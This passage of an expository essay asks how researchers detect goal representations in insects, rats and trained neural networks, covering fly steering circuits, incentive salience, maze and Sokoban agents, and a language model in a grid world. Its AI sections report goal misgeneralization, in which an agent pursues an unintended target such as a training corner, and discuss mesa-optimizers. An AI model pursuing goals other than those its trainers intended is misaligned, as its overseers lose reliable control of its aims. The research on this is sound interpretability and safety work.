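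An experiment with honeybees shows how hard it is to measure a flying bee's intended course. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) trained bees to a feeder 12.4 metres away, then made them fly the first 2 metres through a tunnel that pointed up to 45° to one side. On leaving the tunnel, both the trained bees and bees that had only followed a dance turned back toward where the food should have been.

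After a 45° detour, a bee that resumed its old compass direction would turn by 45°, while one that headed for the feeder's location would turn by 52°. The bees' flight directions varied by far more than that 7° difference, so the average turn can't show which they were doing. A longer detour or a sharper angle would widen the difference, but when Hadjitofi and colleagues tried angles of 60° and 90°, many bees refused to fly through the tunnel.

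### Which of these animals has a goal in mind?

Carruthers accepts that much insect behaviour is rigid, citing caterpillars and the *Sphex* wasp. He points out that this doesn't show that insects lack beliefs and desires, since people have both and some of their behaviour, such as sneezing, is rigid too. He argues that bees have beliefs and desires because a bee can use the same information to fly to nectar or to fly home. He expects the argument to cover other insects that navigate, and it doesn't require them to have a mental map.

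His argument works for one kind of ant memory but not for another. An ant stores a vector for a food site and reverses it to get home. If experimenters repeatedly make the ant return from a slightly different spot, it adjusts its home vector, and its food vector changes by the same angle. A single memory therefore seems to serve both trips. But a view learned on the way home doesn't help the ant on the way out, and an ant that knows two separate routes can get lost if someone moves it from one to the other while it is heading home.

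The food vector is also the best candidate in these experiments for a represented goal in an insect. It exists before the trip starts and can lead the ant to a feeder that is now empty. It produces different movements depending on where the ant has already walked, as Ward's test requires. The ant can also switch from A's vector to B's when A is unrewarding. Webb (2019), in *The minds of insects*, makes a similar point about the nest, which an ant can't perceive from more than a few centimetres away. Keeping track of something out of contact is arguably a hallmark of representation. But the home vector mainly records where the nest is. On the way home the target is always a sum of zero, which could be built into the ant's wiring, like the line follower's zero offset.

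Returning to an empty spot isn't enough to show any of this. *Machine Vision-Based Quantification of Colony-Level Homing Adaptation in Apis mellifera* (2026) reports that when beekeepers move a hive's entrance, returning bees first go to its old position and then search nearby. In *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers* (2012), bumblebees kept visiting a flower's location after the researchers had removed the flower. Either a stored location or a learned sequence of flights could explain these visits, and all three delivery robots also drive to the old depot.

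More tests can narrow the options, as they can for the cat at the mousehole, but they have two limits. The first is that a list of memorized vectors can produce the same behavior as a map. An animal that travels directly between any two of five places might have a map, or it might have stored 20 vectors, one for each direction of travel between each pair. Only a direct trip that the animal has had no chance to learn is evidence against the list, and it is hard to be sure which trips those are for a wild bee that has explored for days.

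The other limit comes from path integration itself. An ant on its way to B steers by the difference between B's stored vector and the sum of its steps so far, and its path reveals only that difference. If it stops a metre short, it may have remembered B as a metre too near or overestimated how far it has walked. In the stilts experiment, the experimenters could identify the source of one kind of error because they knew how they had altered the ants' legs. In general, though, finding out which vector is wrong requires looking inside the ant.

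## Brain recordings and interventions: goal directions and motivation

An ant's path shows only the difference between the way it is going and the way it is trying to go. Researchers who record from an animal's brain can look for the two directions separately. An animal usually faces the way it wants to go, though, so a cell that tracks one direction will usually seem to track the other too. To tell them apart, researchers have to push the animal off course. A signal that stays the same while the animal faces the wrong way is a candidate for its goal direction. Researchers can then alter that signal and see whether the animal sets off in a new direction, just as someone could change "junction 14" to "junction 9" in the map robot's memory. Fruit flies provide the clearest example so far.

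### A fly on a ball

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, fixed flies in place above a foam ball floating on air. A curved screen showed a blue bar that shifted in the fly's view as it turned, much as the sun would. Flies in this setup often pick an apparently arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, found that some flies return to the same direction morning after morning.

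The fly's compass is a ring of cells called EPG neurons. One patch of the ring is more active than the rest, and this patch moves around the ring as the fly turns. Mussells Pires and colleagues looked for a goal signal in the FC2 neurons, which lie side by side in a part of the brain called the fan-shaped body and also have one active patch. While a fly walked steadily, both patches stayed roughly where they were. The researchers then suddenly moved the bar by 90° and held it there for two seconds, which for the fly was like being rotated. On average, the EPG patch moved by about 90°, while the FC2 patch did not measurably move. When the fly regained control of the bar, it turned back to its old direction.

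The researchers analysed only trials in which the fly clearly turned back, because they could assume only in those trials that its goal hadn't changed. That is sensible, but it means they identified the goal signal by comparing it with a goal they had inferred from behaviour.

Their next experiment avoids this problem. They made the FC2 neurons of 16 flies sensitive to light and used a laser to activate one of two spots in the fan-shaped body. From the distance between the spots, they predicted that the flies would switch between two directions about 173° apart. The flies' average headings differed by 166°. Flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch this way. The directions themselves varied from fly to fly because each fly's compass is aligned differently with the outside world.

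The flies turned until they reached a certain direction and then held it. If the laser had simply triggered a turn, they should have kept turning the same way wherever they were facing. Other cells behave more like triggers. When Mussells Pires and colleagues activated the endings of PFL3 neurons on one side of the brain, flies usually turned toward that side.

### From two angles to a turn

The PFL3 neurons receive both the heading signal and the goal signal. One group promotes left turns and the other right turns. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) report that each group receives a copy of the heading shifted by 67.5°, to the left for one group and to the right for the other. Each group's activity then depends on how closely its copy matches the goal.

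Let *H* be the heading and *G* the goal, both in degrees clockwise from north. In a simplified version of the calculation, the two groups' activities are

left = cos(*G* − (*H* − 67.5°)) and right = cos(*G* − (*H* + 67.5°)).

Subtracting the second from the first gives about 1.85 sin(*H* − *G*), and a positive result means a left turn. Suppose the fly is heading east, at 90°, and its goal is 60°. The left group's copy of the heading is 22.5°, which is 37.5° from the goal, and the right group's is 157.5°, which is 97.5° from it. The left group is more active, so the fly turns left. Negative numbers in the table mean below-average activity, since a cell can't fire a negative number of times.

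| Heading | Goal | Left group | Right group | PFL2 neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 60° | 0.79 | −0.13 | −0.87 | Turns left |
| 60° | 60° | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1 | Keeps straight |
| 90° | 120° | −0.13 | 0.79 | −0.87 | Turns right |
| 240° | 60° | −0.38 | −0.38 | 1 | Turns fast, to either side |

In the real circuit, each cell adds its two inputs and converts the sum into a firing rate, and the circuit then compares the two groups' totals. Mussells Pires and colleagues built a model of all 24 PFL3 neurons from their wiring. It settled on the goal with an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.06° across goal directions.

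The last row of the table shows a weakness of this design, which engineers call false nulling. The two groups balance when the fly faces directly away from its goal, just as they do when it faces the goal, so they give it no signal to turn. Yet Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turned at least as fast after a 180° jump of the scene as after a 90° one. They attribute this to the PFL2 neurons, which receive a copy of the heading shifted by 180° and so are most active when the fly faces directly away from its goal. When they activated these cells, flies turned in unpredictable directions and stepped backward if they had been walking forward.

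The PFL2 neurons also help prevent overshooting. The fly's circuit steers more strongly when the error is large and more gently near the goal, whereas the line follower uses the same gain for all offsets.

### A compass setting or a represented goal?

Westeinde and colleagues compare the circuit to a servomechanism, a machine that keeps a device pointed at a chosen angle. The comparison suggests a resettable reference value, like a thermostat's setting. The FC2 signal meets Ward's test for a represented goal because the same signal produces left or right turns depending on the heading. On a generous reading, however, the thermostat's dial also meets the test.

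One difference is that the fly's own memory can set the angle. In another experiment, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into the wind. They then stopped the air and abruptly moved the bar by 180°. The flies typically turned back to face where the wind had come from, and some did this for all six wind directions tested. Flies with silenced EPG neurons still faced the wind while it blew, but didn't return to its direction afterwards. Silencing about 10 of the 24 PFL3 neurons had a smaller effect. These flies held an average of 0.55 to 1.33 fewer of the six directions, depending on the method.

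The goal can also change within seconds. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies walk in the dark through a virtual corridor that smelled of cider vinegar. The flies followed its edge, repeatedly leaving the smell and coming back. Outside the corridor, they could use the wind to orient themselves but not to locate the smell. The FC2 patch nevertheless began to point toward the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. When the researchers silenced the FC2 neurons, flies made fewer successful returns.

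These flies steered by a remembered direction rather than a remembered place. If the researchers removed the corridor while a fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to the smell, even when this took it hundreds of millimetres from its last encounter. A direction has no end point, so the fly can't tell from this memory that it should have arrived by now, whereas the map robot would stop at the empty yard.

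The FC2 signal is therefore best described as a reference that can be reset, including by memory. It controls more than steering, since it also reaches the PFL2 neurons, and flies walk faster when they face the goal direction. But nobody has shown a fly using the signal to choose between routes or work out the remaining distance, as the map robot does with "junction 14".

It is also unclear whether the FC2 neurons store the goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw the patch of active FC2 neurons drift at times when the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged. The goal may instead be stored in the strength of the connections to these neurons, in which case the FC2 neurons would only pass it on to the steering cells.

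Whether FC2 cells look like "goal cells" depends on the situation. Siliciano and colleagues found that when the fly was inside the smell, the FC2 patch followed its current heading. Someone who had recorded only there would have called them heading cells. A turn also doesn't always mean that the goal has changed. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes a steering neuron that receives goal-related signals and also signals from the systems for smell and temperature, so a fly could turn toward a smell while its goal signal did not change.

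### Goal signals in bats and rats

In mammals, most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus. Ayelet Sarel and her co-authors (2017) recorded from bats flying to a landing perch and found cells tuned to the direction of the goal. Many of these cells stayed tuned to it even when a barrier hid the goal, and some were also tuned to its distance. According to *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, this activity faded over 10 to 15 minutes after the experimenters moved the goal.

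A bat cell of this kind might fire most when the perch is 30° to the left of the way the bat is facing. It responds to the goal's direction relative to the animal's heading, as the fly's PFL3 groups do, so its activity changes whenever the bat turns. Mussells Pires and colleagues make the same comparison. The fly's goal signal is in other cells, which researchers found by looking for activity that didn't change when the fly turned.

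The honeycomb maze separates the direction of a rat's goal from the direction it moves, because the rat often has to step sideways or away from the goal to reach it. The rat waits on a platform until the experimenter raises two neighbouring ones, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches the unmarked goal. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed recordings of place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Several times a second, activity sweeps through cells for a series of spots, as if tracing a short path from the rat. In 137,651 sweeps from five rats, the path tended to point toward the goal, whichever way the rat was moving or facing. The sweeps were longer when the goal was farther away, and after the experimenters changed the goal, they tended to point toward the new one rather than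 the old one.

Yu and colleagues also looked at the last five seconds before each choice, when the rat couldn't yet know which platforms would rise. Sweeps pointed toward the goal more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the rat's distance from the goal. The direction of the sweeps didn't correlate with how the rat moved before or afterwards, so they weren't simply plans for the next movement.

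That makes the sweeps a good candidate for a represented goal, but this study doesn't show that they guide the rat, because greater attention might improve both the sweeps and the rat's choice of platforms. To test that, someone would have to redirect the sweeps toward a different place and see whether the rat went there, as Mussells Pires and colleagues did with the fly's goal direction.

Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, did intervene, though in a different way. Their rats ran along a straight track with ten water wells, stopping at both ends and at one well in the middle. The middle stop moved to a different well for the second block of trials and back to the original for the third. Because the rats ran the same route each time, differences in brain activity were more likely to reflect the goals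 than the route.

Hippocampal activity in the first block differed from that in the second by 3.73 units on the researchers' scale, but from that in the third by only 1.91. The code for the rat's position hardly changed between blocks. A decoder trained on all the blocks located the rat to within about 12.6 cm on average, no worse than decoders trained on each block separately. When the researchers silenced the nucleus reuniens, which links the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, the difference in hippocampal activity between goals shrank, but the code for position remained.

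This is somewhat like the map robot's separate map and destination entry. However, silencing a signal shows only what depends on it. When Packard and McGaugh silenced the caudate nucleus, rats stopped repeating a turn, but that didn't show what the silenced cells had represented. In the track experiment, the signal distinguishes one set of three wells from another. The researchers call that difference "goal state", but it might equally reflect which wells currently give water.

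Two further findings suggest caution about such labels. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* notes that many studies found extra place fields near goals, but generally when rats repeated the same paths. Studies in which rats had to keep planning new paths did not find them. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) reported that many place cells fire most when the rat faces particular points, which cluster around the goal and move when it moves. Yu and colleagues obtained similar cells in a simulation that fed the goal's direction into a different set of cells, so a cell can look tuned to a goal because of a signal that originates elsewhere.

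### "Wanting" in quotation marks

A goal signal can indicate where an animal is trying to go without indicating how strongly it is trying. Westeinde and colleagues noticed that flies corrected some jumps of the scene vigorously and ignored others. In their model, one number scales the inputs to the steering cells, so the fly can steer weakly or strongly toward the same angle. They suggest the brain may adjust its commitment to a goal this way.

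Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have studied a different kind of motivational strength, which they call incentive salience. It is the pull that a reward, or a cue for one, exerts on an animal that encounters it. Berridge writes this as "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from two other things:

- **"Liking"** is the pleasure reaction to a reward. In rats, researchers judge it from mouth movements, such as licking the lips after sugar.
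- **Wanting without quotation marks** is desire in the ordinary sense, for an outcome that one has in mind and expects to be good.

Having a goal and feeling drawn to it usually go together, but not always. *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* describes how Robinson and Berridge investigated a dopamine system that many people had assumed produced pleasure. Manipulating it did not reliably change pleasure reactions, and they concluded that it produces "wanting" instead. This could explain why someone with an addiction may feel drawn to a drug that she no longer enjoys and has decided to give up. Conversely, a person can plan a trip to the dentist and carry out every step without feeling drawn to the dentist's surgery when she sees it.

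In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge traces the idea to two earlier psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the state of the body. Food and cues for food attract a hungry animal more than a full one, and even seawater tastes rewarding to an animal short of sodium.

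### The lever that predicted salt

Mike Robinson and Berridge tested this dependence on bodily state in 2013. Whenever a certain metal lever slid into the cage, the rats received a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths. They found it disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which these rats had never experienced before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although such strong salt had always tasted unpleasant to them.

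Suppose the salt was worth −10 to the rats during training and would be worth +8 after depletion. The table shows three ways a rat might value the lever.

| What determines the lever's value | During training | First encounter after depletion |
|---|---|---|
| A value stored for the lever | −10 | −10 |
| A prediction of salt, and the value the rat has learned for salt | −10 | −10 |
| A prediction of salt, and what salt is worth to the body now | −10 | +8 |

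Only the third account predicts what the rats did. The second follows Dickinson and Balleine's explanation of lever pressing, in which a rat learns a food's new value only by tasting it. If the learned value of salt as a goal had guided the rats in the salt experiment, they would have stayed away from the lever. Instead, the lever attracted them before they had any chance to learn that salt was now good. Gnawing the lever also makes little sense as a way of getting salt, since the lever was only a signal and the salt had always come whatever the rat did.

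So motivational pull can occur without a represented goal. The rats still had to connect the lever with salt in particular, or a need for sodium wouldn't have made the lever attractive. Peter Dayan and Berridge acknowledged this in 2014, arguing that the brain can evaluate a cue by combining what it predicts with the body's present state. The rats seem to have represented salt as an outcome, and used that representation, without first having salt as a goal.

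The contrast with lever pressing may also be weaker than it looks. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that sodium-depleted rats respond more for salt too, even the first time they are depleted. Salt may be a special case, because animals have an inborn appetite for it. Or nearby cues may drive the extra responding, without any change in how the rat values salt as a goal. A single rise in pressing isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

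The experiment also does not separate "wanting" from "liking". *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that sodium depletion increases both for salt. The case for separating them rests more on experiments that change dopamine, such as one the paper uses in which amphetamine changes how strongly a cue for sugar attracts an animal.

The role of dopamine in salt appetite is uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found signs of increased activity in dopamine-related brain areas when their salt-depleted rats encountered the lever. But in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in one of these areas, the nucleus accumbens, had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although inactivating the whole area reduced their motivation for it. Salt appetite and attraction to a salt cue may depend on different mechanisms, so this result doesn't refute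 Berridge's theory, but it does make it risky to treat dopamine activity as a direct measure of "wanting".

None of these measurements can show whether an animal feels a desire. "Wanting" is defined by what attracts an animal and how hard it works, and Berridge holds that it can occur without any conscious feeling. With people, researchers can at least compare brain scans with reported cravings, but rats can't report what they feel.

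## Inspection of artificial agents: searching trained networks for goals

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units. Researchers can read and overwrite the output of every unit, a number called an activation, and rerun the same moment as often as they like. With a rat, they can record from only some of the brain cells, and they can't put the animal through exactly the same experience twice.

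Many such networks learn by reinforcement learning, from rewards like those that taught the turn-list robot its turns. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections, called weights, so that the network takes rewarded actions more often. If a network has an entry like "junction 14", training put it there rather than a programmer, so researchers have to find it. They look for activations that carry the location of a goal or the agent's upcoming moves, then alter them, as other researchers did with the fly's goal signal.

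### A log that the robot never reads

Researchers often find such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict it from a network's activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose a network has two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's multipliers are (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "right". The totals are 3 for "left" and 2 for "right", so the probe picks "left".

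As with the map robot's destination entry, reading the information doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe could also read a log that the robot never consulted. Researchers therefore also change the activations and observe what the agent does. In the example, adding the multipliers for "right" to the activations makes them 3 and 3, and the totals become 3 for left and 6 for right. This change guarantees that the probe reads "right", so researchers have to check whether the agent actually turns right.

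If the change doesn't affect the agent's behavior, the network may still use the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere or the probe may have relied on the wrong activations.

### The mouse that runs to an empty corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers then put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds this maze to test ways of preventing the problem, credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

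The mouse could still solve mazes, so it hadn't simply lost its skills in unfamiliar conditions. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. They found the same pattern in a video game where the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to seek the coin anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level. The mouse, by contrast, kept using location as a guide until the training region for the cheese was quite large.

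These experiments identify an end state, but as usual it is uncertain how to describe it. The agent in the coin game might have been moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end, and Langosco and colleagues needed further tests before they could favour the first description.

### Eleven channels and a piece of cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network controlling one of these mice. It had 3.5 million adjustable numbers and took a small picture of the maze as input. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. The researchers collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them, and the researchers could use three distances to predict with 82% accuracy whether it would. The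 mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for how far it had to walk.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

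The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a place they chose. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual path to the corner. They measured control by the mouse's typical probability, per step, of taking the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.65 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

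Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they could equally be perceptions. Suppose the map robot's destination entry was "depot" and its map marked the depot at junction 14. Moving the mark to junction 9 would redirect the robot without changing the destination entry. The cheese edits look more like moving the mark. In another experiment, the researchers computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it. The mouse then sought the cheese less, often as if it couldn't see it. Adding the difference when cheese was already present didn't make the mouse seek it more, as it might have if the difference measured how much the mouse wanted cheese. Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations may be the best comparison, because a single state seems both to represent where the cheese is and to direct the mouse there.

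The network may not need to store the corner's location. The corner stayed in the same place throughout training, so the tendency to go there could be built into the weights, just as the line follower's zero can be built into its wiring. Mini and colleagues strengthened this tendency by adding the difference between the network's activations in two mazes, one of which extended higher in the top right. Subtracting that difference didn't weaken the tendency.

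### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull them, so one careless push against a wall can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and his co-authors trained a network to play the game well without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

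Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if either ever happened. Each probe was given only the 32 activations that one layer of the network held for that square. These probes did far better than ones given the board itself, so their success probably didn't come from just calculating the moves from the positions of the walls and boxes.

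The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network does three rounds of computation per move, so Bush and colleagues gave it 15 extra rounds by making the player stand still for five moves. Over those rounds, the arrows came to match the player's later behaviour more closely. In some levels, the network extended a route from a box and a target at once, or dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

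To test whether the arrows guided the player, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's multipliers for "never" along the short route and those for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. For the player's path, this worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. For the path of a box, it worked in 56%, 73% and 81% of attempts in the three layers. Random changes of similar size worked in at most 34% of attempts.

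### Readable but barely used

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar interventions on difficult levels not designed for the test. The table compares how well each probe read the information with how often changing that information changed the player's actions to match. The reading score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect probe scores 100.

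| What the probe reads | Reading score | Interventions that worked | Worked for at least one alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72 | 7% | 21% |
| Which box comes next | 74 | 5.5% | 15% |
| Which target comes next | 54 | 5% | 13% |

The last column accounts for moves that would obviously ruin the level, which the player tended not to make even under intervention. The next target is the closest of these to a goal, and changing it had little effect. But the interventions changed only one square at a time, so information elsewhere in the network may have conflicted with them.

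The weak results for the player's direction were partly due to the probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the same network by hand and found that many stored planned moves directly. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Changing these channels redirected the player's movement in 53% of cases, compared with 21% using the earlier probe, which had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that held paths reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing that of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

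Taufeeque and colleagues also explained how the network builds a plan. At each round, its weights extend a route by a square or so, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes lead away from the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign that the network held competing plans at once, but in the later study, when a level had two equally good routes, both appeared before one suppressed the other.

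Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's path channels don't store a lower value for longer routes, even though training deducted 0.1 points per move. The player usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two. An observer who inferred from the player's moves that the network represents length as a penalty would therefore be wrong about the mechanism.

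They conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Hubinger and his co-authors introduced for a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for planning is strong, but there is weaker evidence that the network represents its goal separately, because the eight channels that mark objects mostly record where the targets are, as the mouse's channels do for cheese. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the weights.

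Inspection also explained behaviour that looks aimless. The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses it points. When it started such a circle, the plan that Taufeeque and colleagues decoded was worse than at comparable moments, scoring 51 rather than 68. The plan then improved faster during the circle. Making the player wait six moves before it began playing removed about three quarters of the early circles. It had apparently learned to walk in circles while its plan improved. An experimenter who scored only its moves would have counted the circles against it.

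### A language model in a grid world

In 2026, Arghal and colleagues applied the same approach to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose internal activations anyone can inspect because OpenAI has published its weights. The prompt told the model to get from its position, A, to the goal, G, in as few steps as possible, and showed it a text drawing of the current grid before each move. The model therefore didn't have to form this goal itself, or remember between moves where G was.

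The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side and ranged from open rooms to mazes with a single path. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and the model crossed each grid ten times. They used a standard search program to find the optimal moves. All of the model's moves were optimal in open grids, but only 67% were optimal in the densest mazes. Mirroring, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit like "go right and down".

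Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its few suboptimal moves went toward the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, it took the key in 67% of runs. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. But the prompt alone might explain the behavior, since it described what keys do and stressed that the agent must have one before it can open a door.

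### What the model's map looks like

To find out what information about the grid the model encoded, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt and again just after its written reasoning. Probes used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict what the square contained. A linear probe was right for 39% of squares in 11 × 11 grids, and a small neural network for 76%. The decoded maps were blurred, in that they nearly always marked the goal's true square but also marked its neighbours, and they placed walls poorly. The square rated most likely to hold the goal was on average less than two steps from the right one, even in the largest grids.

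After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%. A second decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after, but it predicted all of the first five moves correctly more often before reasoning, in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do this in 0.1% of cases, but that is a weak baseline, because routes often continue in one direction and a decoder with only the goal's rough direction would beat it. The model seems to lose detail about the grid as it chooses its next move, or at least to store that detail where these probes can't read it.

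A wrong turn may be a sensible move for an agent that is mistaken about where the goal is. The table therefore shows how often the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and on its decoded map, and what share of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Optimal on the real grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the map |
|---|---|---|---|
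| 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 9 | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 13 | 79% | 79% | 65% |
| 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |

On average, 58% of the wrong moves fitted the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the moves must have matched by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid at least as well as they fitted the map meant to explain them. The fit to the map improved when the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions each for the agent and the goal, but almost any move would then fit some combination of positions.

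Their attempt to intervene didn't settle what role the map plays. They copied activations from the model's run on one 7 × 7 grid into its run on another, which differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for a different move. Copying one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes from the text of the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result is weak evidence about where the goal is stored. The researchers think the information is spread over many layers. So far, researchers have only read the language model's map, while they have both read and rewritten the Sokoban network's plan.

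### Can a probe tell one goal from another?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that behavioural scores measure goals objectively, and they have similar doubts about inspecting a network's internals. They discuss a 2024 study by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained a classifier to tell from a network's activations whether its training had used sparse or dense feedback. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback, such as a reward only on arrival, as a sign of goal-directedness. The worry about this label is justified, because the turn-list robot that learned its turns was rewarded only at the red gate and still ended up with a list of turns.

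Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so a probe trained on some of them may fail on others. This is a stronger objection to a universal goal detector than to studying one network at a time, as the maze and Sokoban researchers did. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks they had trained separately.

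To support their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but concede that the classifier may have been unsuited to the job. This concession seems important, because networks can do the same task with quite different weights. For example, multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by 6 and then by 1. The maze and Sokoban studies instead examined activations within a single network, and tested their interpretations by changing those activations.

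A harder objection is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In a similar experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A probe that located the yellow line during training might therefore have been detecting the location of anything yellow. Swapping objects can reveal such mistakes, but only for the alternatives someone thinks to test. Even a complete list of what the agent responds to wouldn't show whether its trainers meant it to collect lines.

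A system may also have no internal state that represents its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study in which Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells in mice that track progress through a task, whatever the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that an animal can reach a goal by representing its progress rather than the goal itself. The corner-seeking mouse may be a simpler example, if its destination exists only in its network's weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that probes can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations. That avoids having to decide what an internal state means, but it has the same limits as any behavioural test.

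### Rewards without a test of wanting

None of these experiments was designed to test whether the agents want anything, and it isn't obvious which part of a network such a test should examine. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. In the coin game, the actor learned to go right, while the critic learned to assign a high value to a location. The actor's tendency is the better candidate for a desire if desire is what moves an agent, but the critic's estimate is the better candidate if desire is what an agent evaluates as good.

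The maze and Sokoban agents learned from the consequences of their own actions, as Butlin requires for agency. Under Schroeder's theory of desire, whether the maze agent wants cheese depends on whether a representation of cheese drives that learning. The researchers examined these networks after training, so their edits to the cheese channels could show an effect on movement but not on learning.

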